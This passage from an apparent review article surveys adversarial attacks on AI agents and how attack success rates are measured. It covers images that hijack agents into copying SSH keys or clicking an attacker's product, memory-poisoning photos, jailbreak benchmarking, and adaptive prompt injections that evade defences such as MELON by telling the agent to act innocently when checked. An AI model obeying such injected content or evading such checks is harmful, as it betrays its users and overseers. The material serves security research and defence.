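Liu and colleagues tested five open models on 120 cases each, combining 15 attacker goals with two web pages and four harmless user tasks. The goals included copying a private SSH key (a file used to log in to other computers), adding an unauthorised shortcut to a settings file, deleting a folder of course notes and stopping a VPN service. They placed a 700 × 500 pixel image at a fixed position on each page and limited the changes to about 32 of the 255 brightness levels. They optimised the image for each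 model using that model's weights.

| Model | Target text produced | Action accepted by parser | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

In 225 cases, the model produced the target text but the parser did not accept it. In another 160, the parser accepted the output but the computer did not reach the intended final state. Judging the attack by text alone would therefore overstate its success. UI-TARS, for example, produced the target text in every case, but the computer never changed in the intended way. The attack succeeded completely in 122 cases, 67 of them with Qwen3.5-4B. The overall success rate for the other four models was 11.5%.

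The attacks failed for different reasons on different models. Aguvis often wrote explanations or incomplete commands that the parser couldn't use. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting. The Qwen models sometimes returned to the user's task, and UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions. Even an accepted command could fail because the wrong window was active or the steps ran in the wrong order.

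Some of the loss before the parser may also reflect a change in test conditions. Liu and colleagues describe the text measure as offline, while the other two come from live runs, where the browser redraws the page and may crop or compress the image. The attack was very sensitive to such changes. In a separate position test, it produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at the original location, but in none of 96 attempts at eight other locations.

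In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file to the attacker's folder, and then went back to the user's task of preparing to install a program. A user might not notice such an attack, and a check that looked only at whether the agent finished its task could have missed it. However, all the harmless tasks in the main test already required a terminal, so the attacker did not have to get the agent to open one during unrelated work.

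### Optimising for the whole pipeline

A seller can't be sure where a product will appear on the page or what number the agent will give it. An image optimised to produce "click 7" may make the agent click another seller's product after the shop reorders its results. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents WebMirage, an attack designed for these changing conditions.

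WebMirage finds the places on a page where a product photo could appear. It then builds many versions of the page, with the altered photo in different places and different competing photos around it. For each version, it works out the label the agent would give the attacker's product and uses that label in the target command.

The last part of the method deals with the parser, which keeps only a few tokens of the model's response, such as "CLICK" and a label. WebMirage analyses the agent's code to find those tokens and leaves the rest out of the loss. If a₁ to a_m are the tokens that matter, the attack solves

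minimise over δ: the average over (s, z) of [ −(1/m) × Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | page with x + δ in place s among photos z) ]

Here x is the original photo and δ is the change to it, which alters each pixel value by at most 16/255. The label depends on the version of the page, so the tokens aⱼ do too.

Han and colleagues tested WebMirage on 2,250 tasks, of which 1,710 used 13 public websites and 540 used the shop in VisualWebArena. The tasks included shopping, booking accommodation and choosing a tutor. The researchers swapped the photos inside their own browser, so the altered images never reached the real sites. An attack counted as successful if the browser clicked the attacker's item. WebMirage's average success rate was 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for Chameleon, the strongest of three earlier attacks.

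The earlier attacks were at a disadvantage because Han and colleagues had to adapt them to this task. One was designed to make agents type private information into a form. Wu and colleagues' attack targeted a separate captioner, which most of these agents did not have. Chameleon was designed to make agents open a particular web address, and its adapted version always targeted the same label, even when the attacker's product had a different one.

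A more controlled comparison changed only the target text. When WebMirage had to make the model produce a full response, averaging 88 tokens, it succeeded 70.4% of the time. Targeting only the tokens that the software used, an average of 9.5, raised this to 91.9%. The optimisation then converged in 441 rounds on average, while the full-response version had not converged after 1,500.

The 91.9% figure comes from tests on page arrangements the attacker had used during optimisation, but with new user requests. On unseen arrangements, the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points for shopping, accommodation and tutoring, and by 5.2 to 8.1 points for home services. In a harder shopping test, which moved the photo up to three times and changed its competitors, the success rate was 80.0%.

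Photo size mattered more. Success averaged 62.8% when the photo covered 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. In the shopping tasks, lowering the limit on pixel changes from ε = 16/255 to 8/255 reduced success from 93.8% to 73.2%. When the product was irrelevant to the user's request, the agent clicked the altered photo in only 1.8% to 3.0% of cases.

Once an agent had clicked the attacker's item, it usually completed the task with that item. With an agent called SeeAct, the attack got the intended click in 90.0% of tasks and led to the final purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%. Of the 265 runs that failed after the click, most were stopped by login pages, pop-ups or pages that didn't load. The agent lost track of the attacker's item in only 25 of them.

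### Why the defences missed the altered photo

Han and colleagues tested three existing defences for web agents:

| Defence | What it checks | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| WebSentinel | injected instructions in the page's text | 86.5% | 98.6% |
| Consistency check | whether image captions match what the agent sees | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| WebGuard | whether the proposed action is risky | 91.9% | 100.0% |

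These defences have little to detect in this attack because the photo contains no written instruction, the caption need not change, and shopping agents normally click on products. The accuracy without a defence is 100% because Han and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent had completed correctly without an attack.

Altering every image before the agent sees it helped somewhat more. JPEG compression reduced attack success to 75.2%, and a slight blur reduced it to 82.5%. Strong random noise reduced it to 45.7%, but also lowered the agent's accuracy to 58.5%. An attacker who expected compression or blur could include it in the optimisation, so these figures may overstate the protection.

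Han and colleagues also designed a defence specifically against WebMirage. It replaced simple labels such as "A" with random six-character codes that changed at every step, so the attacker could no longer prepare a photo for a small set of likely labels. The attack's average success rate on SeeAct's shopping tasks fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the models' accuracy without an attack also fell, from 100% to 15.9%. Because the models could barely use the new labels, the low attack rate is weak evidence that the defence would protect a working agent. Training models to use random labels might restore their accuracy, but it could also make the attack effective again.

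AgentHijack suggests placing checks closer to the agent's actions, such as asking for confirmation before it copies files or changes system settings. Liu and colleagues did not test these checks. The checks would work better against attacks that run terminal commands than against attacks that swap one product for another, unless the user also had to approve the item and price.

### Why 20.3% and 91.9% cannot be ranked

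The final success rates of AgentHijack and WebMirage measure different things. An AgentHijack image has to make the model write an exact terminal command unrelated to the user's request, often as part of several actions. A WebMirage photo only has to change which item the agent clicks, a target of a few tokens, when the user already wants it to click something similar.

The tests also used different models, pages and attack limits. AgentHijack allowed changes about twice as large and used a large image, yet had the lower success rate, so the limits on the image don't explain the gap. WebMirage excluded tasks that the agent could not complete without an attack, while AgentHijack counted all 600 cases. A stolen private key is also a very different kind of harm from an overpriced kettle. A fair comparison of the methods would use the same agent and the same goal for both.

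### Altered images in long-term memory

An image can also affect an agent long after the agent first sees it. Some agents save pictures and conversations, then retrieve the most relevant ones when the user asks a related question. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) attacked this kind of memory. Suppose a user with a dairy allergy shares a photo of pasta with Parmesan. An attacker who controls the service hosting the photo alters it so that the agent remembers a bowl of fruit. When the user later asks whether the meal was safe, the agent says yes.

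The July 2026 paper describes an attacker with no access to the agent's models. The attacker optimises the photo on three stand-in image encoders, all versions of CLIP, using 1,000 PGD-like steps with ε = 16/255. This makes the encoders represent the photo much as they would a chosen target picture, and the attacker hopes the agent's own models will do the same.

Bouzidi and colleagues tested five memory systems with GPT-4o. Poisoning, which replaces a photo in an existing conversation, succeeded 61.6% of the time on average. Injection, which uses a new photo on a topic the user hasn't discussed before, succeeded 58.4% of the time. Results varied widely between memory systems, with injection rates ranging from 37.5% to 81.3%. Each set of conversations had only 16 planted photos, four in each of four categories, so one extra success could raise a rate by about six percentage points.

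Success rates also varied by model. With one of the memory systems, poisoning succeeded 6.0% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 75.7% to 89.2% of the time against four other closed models. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was less resistant to injection, which succeeded 56.3% of the time.

The pixels alone may not have caused these results. According to the paper, the attacker changes only the image, but the procedure in its appendix also replaces the stored caption. The example caption for poisoning states the false answer twice. An attacker who could alter only the photo might therefore succeed less often. The tests also counted false or misdirected answers rather than actions, so they don't show how often an agent would go on to order the wrong food.

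Filtering the images worked better here than it did against WebMirage, but the filters were much stronger than the ones Han and colleagues used. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, a strong blur reduced average injection success from 35.9% to 15.6%, and heavy JPEG compression reduced it to 18.8%. Asking a language model to check the captions before the agent stored them had no effect, because the false captions were fluent and plausible.

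### Open models and closed agents

AgentHijack and WebMirage attacked only models with publicly available weights, and used those weights to create the attacks. The results apply most directly to companies that build agents on such models, since an attacker can download the same weights and test attacks privately. Most of the models in WebMirage date from 2023 and 2024, and the study left out agents that click by giving screen coordinates instead of choosing a labelled item. Neither study measured how often an altered photo would make a current closed agent, such as one built on Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, take a harmful action.

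Altered images can mislead closed models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that images optimised on stand-in encoders misled commercial models more often than earlier attacks of this kind. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), images optimised on the open model Qwen-VL led GPT-4o to produce harmful text 17.0% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 34.8%. Those three models are now old, and the test covered only their text output, without passing it to a parser or tool.

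## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Chao and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 48% of harmful requests to GPT-4, while Mehrotra and colleagues measured 60% for the same attack and model. Both figures can be right, because an attack success rate (ASR) depends on the test setup as well as on the attack and the model.

The underlying probability that an ASR estimates depends on the number of tries at each goal (K), as well as on the goals (D), conditions (C) and success criterion (s) that Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to specify. In symbols,

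α = P(at least one of K tries meets criterion s), for goals drawn from D under conditions C

Comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) makes sense if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity). Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to medical trials. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on an old drug survive for three years, the new drug may be no better. Larger trials would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

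### One try or 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared GCG with Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. One of these settings is temperature, and raising it makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 89% and GCG had 31%.

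Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation and GCG had very different numbers of chances to succeed. Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses to each request, eight from each of 49 settings, and a scoring model selected the most promising one for the judge. GCG searched for 500 steps, then collected a single response using its final suffix.

If every try at a goal has the same probability p of success and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

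1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model gives a harmful answer on 1% of independent attempts (p = 0.01), a test that allows 392 attempts (K = 392) would report a 98% chance of success, while a test that allows one would report 1%. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses from each setting. On the 13B model, the one-try ASR stayed at about 20% for most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. A higher temperature made success less likely for many requests, but it also gave some requests that had almost never succeeded a small chance. An invented example with two requests shows why this matters:

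| | Chance for request 1 | Chance for request 2 | ASR with one try | ASR with 49 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 40% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| High temperature | 35% | 5% | 20% | 96% |

Repetition alone can therefore rival an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The requests came from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024), who allowed about 50 tries per request. The best method in that comparison reached 88% on the same model, and most stayed below 60%. Because the two studies used different judges, the figures don't establish how much the best method adds to repetition. But they show that a jailbreak tested with 50 tries needs a baseline of 50 plain tries, whereas Junjie Chu and colleagues used a baseline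 of one plain try.

A later experiment supports this at a more ordinary temperature. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded on the first try under any of three judges. After 100 tries at a temperature of 0.8, a search for refusal phrases gave an ASR of 100%, a judge model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave 50%, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. Repetition did produce harmful answers, but about half of the successes counted by the phrase search were probably incoherent or irrelevant replies.

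Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many responses each could collect. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses. DeepInception, which sets the request inside a layered science-fiction story, succeeded 32% of the time with one response. When each could collect up to five, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewording attack fell to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

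The same problem arises with agents. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports results for five prompt-injection tasks against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average ASR was 57% with one try and 80% with 25. If every try had a 57% chance of success on every task, at least one of 25 independent tries would almost always succeed. The increase was smaller because the chance of success differed greatly between tasks, so an average ASR can't be used as p in the formula.

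The average also gave equal weight to tasks that differed widely in harm. One task was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, while another was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Two agents could therefore both score 57% while posing very different risks.

### Which version of the attack?

Most attacks have settings, such as the prompt template, and papers differ in how they combine results across them. Suppose one template works on goals 1 to 6 out of ten and another works on goals 5 to 9. The better template has an ASR of 60%, the average is 55%, and an attacker who tries both succeeds on 90% of the goals. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, some papers use "Top-1" for the best template's score, and others use it for the share of goals on which at least one template works.

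An attack's success rate can vary widely with its settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested bijection learning, which teaches the target a made-up code and then sends the harmful request in that code. They tried 36 combinations of settings on Mistral-7B, with 100 requests. The best combination succeeded on 81% of requests, the average was 16%, and every request succeeded with at least one combination. The attacker had 36 tries per request for that last result, so some of the rise from 81% to 100% may come from repetition. The pattern was similar for PAIR on the same model, where the best of nine combinations succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 40%. At the greatest search depth, 88% of requests succeeded with at least one of the three templates.

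Which of these ASR figures to use depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know which requests are exposed needs the share on which at least one version of the attack succeeds, while someone choosing a single setting for a new test needs each setting's score. Studies also differ in whether testers tune the attack on the same requests they use for the final count, as Biswas and colleagues did with their shared suffixes.

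### Requests that aren't harmful

The requests can also fail to represent what the testers say they are measuring. Junjie Chu and colleagues reported that between 31% and 52% of their 160 requests succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. In some categories the share was above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as a question about using adult dating apps. Of ten requests labelled as forbidden political activity, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two clearly would not. Answering a harmless request raises the ASR without showing that the model is unsafe.

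Comparisons between types of harm have a related weakness. A model may resist requests about crime more often than requests about adult content because the crime requests in the collection are more blatant. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the two success rates would make sense if testers sampled both sets of requests from real use, since the difference would then describe how the model behaves with real users.

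### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose two teams use the same suitable requests, the same number of tries and the same judge. Their ASRs can still mislead if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. For one try per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

E(ASR) is the average ASR that testers would get if they repeated the test many times, and α is the true probability of success. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that the judge counts as successes.

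In their example, attacks on two systems really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected ASRs are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These numbers imply the following error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | True success rate | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 50% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 50% | 60% |

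System B looks less safe only because the judge labels its responses harmful more readily. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge flags 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures, the expected measured attack success rate is 5.9%, and about 85% of the reported successes are false positives. Repeated tries make this worse, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392.

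Real judges behave differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which Claude Haiku appeared safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge (ASR of 24% versus 40%) but less safe under a judge based on ChatGPT (64% versus 36%).

Estimates of how often judges are wrong vary widely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. The best, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first dataset and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. A judge that gave a single overall verdict matched the labels on 85.5% of the second dataset, but about a third of the responses it flagged as successful attacks there were not, according to those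 labels. JADES may have had an advantage on the first dataset, which its designers created.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks on four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. But people had labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals and raised the share of cases most likely to mislead a judge. The result therefore doesn't describe a judge's accuracy on all responses, but it is still relevant to ASRs because an ASR counts flagged responses.

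In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected each attack's ASR by multiplying it by the share of its flagged responses that people also considered harmful. Best-of-N had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N generates many responses per request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless one by mistake. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

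### Correcting for the judge's errors

Testers who know the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems in the example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to the accuracy of models' answers. It estimates the error rates from a sample that people have also labelled, and calculates a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from that sample. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, the correction reduces an ASR of 30% to zero, because testers would expect that ASR even if no attack had succeeded. In that case, Lee and colleagues calculate that the testers need about 200 labelled responses to narrow the interval to less than ten percentage points.

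The correction can also make a comparison worse if testers measure the error rates on one system and apply them to another. Using system B's error rates for system A gives a corrected success rate of (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 27%, so the apparent gap between the two equally safe systems grows from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case with exam questions, where using the same correction for both models gave high confidence that the less accurate one was more accurate.

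Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR − FPR is similar for both models before applying the same correction to both, but warns that similar values are not enough. The example is such a case, with a difference of 60 points for both systems. Testers need human labels for each system, and for each attack if the attacks produce different kinds of response.

### Complying with a request and causing harm

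Two judges can disagree without either being wrong, because they may define a successful attack differently. One may count any response that does what the user asked, while another counts only responses that could plausibly hurt someone. Suppose a user asks for a fake news story and the model writes an absurd one that nobody would believe. The first judge would count it because the model complied, but the second would not because the story is unlikely to cause harm.

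*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers seldom explain which of these they mean. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge model.

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by running eight judges on identical responses. They attacked Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with GCG, using 520 harmful requests for each model, and one author labelled all 1,040 responses. For serious requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a response counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not fully work. For lesser requests, such as those for fake news, the response had to be capable of causing harm.

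| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench's judge | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Four prompts for GPT-4o | 4.4% to 6.3% | 4.6% to 6.2% |

The lowest and highest figures, 1.9% and 7.7%, come from the same 520 responses by Llama-3. Llama-2 looked weaker with HarmBench's judge, while Llama-3 looked weaker with OpenAI Moderation, a service that flags harmful text. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the OpenAI difference was statistically significant. The human labels showed little difference between the models.

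The disagreement came partly from differing definitions and partly from mistakes. HarmBench's judge missed 16 of the 26 successes that the annotator found for Llama-3, and 14 of the 16 were answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator had not counted as successes. The search for refusal phrases identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation is given only the response, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

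Even with a fixed judge, researchers have to choose the score at which an attack counts as a success. In one case, GPT-4o was prompted to score harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

The human labels are one reasonable standard, but another person might have written or applied the criterion differently. Both models were already old when the November 2026 paper came out. Wan and colleagues ran GCG for only 100 steps and tested far fewer swaps per step than Zou and colleagues did, which probably helps explain the low success rates. With so few successes, a handful of disputed responses could change which model has the higher success rate. None of this affects the finding that judges can disagree about the same responses, but the size of the disagreement may be different for newer models or stronger attacks.

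Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger gap when they translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, the attack had an ASR of 96.0% when they searched for refusal phrases and 2.7% when they used their judge model. It ranked first of eight attacks under the phrase search and last under the judge model. Of the 50 responses they selected from Vicuna and read, 31 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor complying.

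A program can often check whether an agent took the harmful action, such as emailing a stranger, but a person still has to decide how much the action matters. For example, someone has to specify whether an innocuous message should count the same as one containing a login code.

### Red-teaming without a rate

A team that only wants to find failures to fix doesn't need an attack success rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exclude such work from their main criticism. But the team must still confirm that each failure is real, so the judge's mistakes still matter.

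The criticism applies when someone uses the results to claim that one model is safer or one attack is stronger. A common answer is to standardise the test, as HarmBench does with its shared requests and judge. This removes many accidental differences, but the same judge can still make different mistakes on different models. Standardisation also isn't always necessary. Testers comparing a system's behaviour in English and French need a common definition of harm, but they may need different requests and judges for each language.

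### Comparisons that hold up

A very large difference between two attack success rates can be reliable even if the judge is imperfect. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that removes the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. All eight judges gave it a higher success rate than GCG, by between 58.1 and 91.0 percentage points. The result is convincing for these two models and this short run of GCG, but it doesn't show how a longer run would have done. Agreement between judges is useful evidence but not proof, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some kinds of request on which judges agreed and were consistently wrong.

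Testers can also calculate whether the judge's errors could reverse a ranking. Suppose human labels show that, for both systems, the judge's TPR is at least 70% and its FPR is at most 10%. If the measured ASRs are 80% and 10%, the first system's true rate is at least 78% and the second's is at most 14%, so the ranking holds. If the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%, the first system's true rate could be as low as 56% and the second's as high as 66%, so the ranking could be reversed. This calculation applies to one try per goal, and chance variation in the sample would widen the ranges.

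Controlled comparisons within a study are usually stronger than comparisons between papers. For example, Han and colleagues compared two target texts for WebMirage and changed nothing else, and a click on the attacker's item is easy to verify. Comparing an attack with plain requests is also sound if both get the same number of tries and the testers check the judge on both kinds of response. Two headline ASRs from different papers seldom support a ranking unless the papers report their goals, tries and judges in enough detail to show that they measured the same thing.

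## Which attacks are stronger, and under what conditions?

For images, an attacker with the model's weights should normally start with PGD. For text, attacks in ordinary language have usually required fewer resources than gradient attacks and have often succeeded more, even on models whose weights are public. With both kinds of input, attackers do much better when they adapt the attack to the model and its defences. Few studies gave competing attacks equal budgets, so some of these comparisons are better supported than others.

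### Why the ranking reverses between images and text

Finding a harmful change to a photo is a well-defined search, and the gradient guides it well. People are bad at this search because they can't see which of a photo's thousands of colour values to raise slightly, so they wrote code to search for attacks on a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues point out that leaving the search to code is unusual in computer security, where people still find most new attacks with some help from automated tools. The exceptions are problems that reduce to a simple search, such as guessing passwords.

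Gradients are much less useful for attacking text, because changing a few words can alter the reply in large and unpredictable ways. But a person can read a refusal, guess what caused it and write a more convincing reason for the request. Attacker models such as the one in PAIR work in a similar way. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

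### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues' October 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, tests language-model defences with adaptive attacks, much as Tramèr and colleagues did for image classifiers. Researchers often rely instead on a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand. The paper covers 12 defences of four kinds:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds a text to the prompt that its designers optimised to block jailbreaks.
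- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to detect attacks.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. One was GCG. Another used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that had five attempts per session to improve an attack. The third was an evolutionary search, with up to 800 queries, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attempts. People also attacked many of the defences in a competition.

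| Defence | Automated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | search | 95% |
| RPO | GCG; reinforcement learning | 96%; 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | reinforcement learning | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | search | 96% |
| Protect AI | search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | search | 94% |
| PIGuard | search | 71% |
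| Model Armor | search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | search | 76%; 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters are for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those for MELON are for Llama-3.3 70B. The defences were tested on different tasks, so the results can't be used to rank them. For example, attacks on StruQ only had to make the model print a fixed phrase, while the search attacks had to make an agent in AgentDojo carry out a harmful action.

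Several of these defences had looked strong in static tests. MetaSecAlign's designers reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, compared with 96% under the adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues measured static rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the adaptive search succeeded at least 95% of the time on most models. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which was already trained against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so Spotlighting did little there even against static attacks.

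A cleaner comparison is between Llama-3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, which is the same model with extra training:

| | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, static attacks | 35% | 5% |
| ASR, adaptive search | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries to first success | 14 | 37 |

MetaSecAlign's training stopped most of the fixed attacks, but it mainly slowed the adaptive search. A test using only fixed attacks would have suggested that the training removed six-sevenths of the risk. The training did not include tool calls, which may explain some of the model's weakness as an agent.

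Both defences lowered the search's success rate against agents built on GPT-5 Mini, from 75% with no defence to 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. The static attacks had never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so they could not be used to measure how much the defences helped. Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches in parallel would raise the lower rates, but they did not test this. PIGuard was the most effective defence overall, with attack success rates of 49% to 71% across four models, but it also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39% on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it.

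Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material. An injection can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed on most of the chosen tasks. These defences only suit some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. The paper is therefore strong evidence against defences that use prompts, filters or training on known attacks, but not against every defence.

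The study by Nasr and colleagues is also weak evidence about gradient attacks, because they tried GCG against only one of the 12 defences, RPO. GCG's success rate there was 96%, almost the same as the 98% for reinforcement learning. Nasr and colleagues base their low opinion of gradient attacks on text on earlier research.

### Adapting to the defence and the model

Attacks on the MELON defence succeed more often when the attacker knows how it works. MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the results of the first run's tool calls. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON concludes that injected text caused it. Nasr and colleagues' attacker model succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON works, because its search happened to find injections that worked only in the normal run. When they gave it full details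 of MELON, it wrote conditional injections that told the agent to behave innocently when summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

Attackers can also adapt to what a model learned in training. GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests to R2D2, the model trained against it. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% with random search, but the steps in between show that the search was not the main reason:

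| Attack on R2D2 | ASR |
|---|---|
| GCG | 6% |
| PAIR | 48% |
| TAP | 61% |
| Standard template | 8% |
| Standard template with random search | 12% |
| Template containing an example to imitate | 90% |
| The same template with random search | 100% |

R2D2 had learned to refuse a harmful request followed by a suffix, so Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the structure of the prompt. The new template alone worked on 45 of 50 requests (90%), and adding random search made it work on the other five. The figures for GCG, PAIR and TAP come from HarmBench, which used different requests and a different judge, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 6% and 90%.

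The same template was less effective on other models, including Llama 2. On GPT-4o, the standard template never worked. A version rewritten for that model worked on 72% of requests, and adding random search raised this to 100%. A tester who runs only a standard set of attacks may therefore miss a weakness that a small change to the prompt would expose.

### People against automated search

In the competition, more than 500 people tried to write prompt injections for agents in AgentDojo, with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know which defence it might have. Nasr and colleagues compared the participants' results with those of the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of the combinations, while for each combination, at least one person succeeded.

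These two figures reflect very different amounts of effort. The search ran once per combination, with up to 800 queries, while many people could attack the same combination independently. If each of 100 people had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. Nasr and colleagues found that the search's results varied a lot between runs, so running it several times would probably have raised its score too.

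Individual people's results were much closer to the search's. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search. People also chose how much effort to spend on each combination. The competition is good evidence that a large group competing for prizes can find attacks that one automated run misses, but it doesn't establish that a skilled person is better than a search with the same number of tries.

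The share of submissions that succeeded is even less useful for comparison. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard and 9.3% succeeded without it. PromptGuard probably didn't make the agent that much easier to attack. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, so many kept submitting new versions of an attack that already worked, and each success raised the rate.

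The search also used a general-purpose model with written instructions, so the comparison doesn't cover attackers trained for the job, such as GPT-Red.

### Equal numbers of calls

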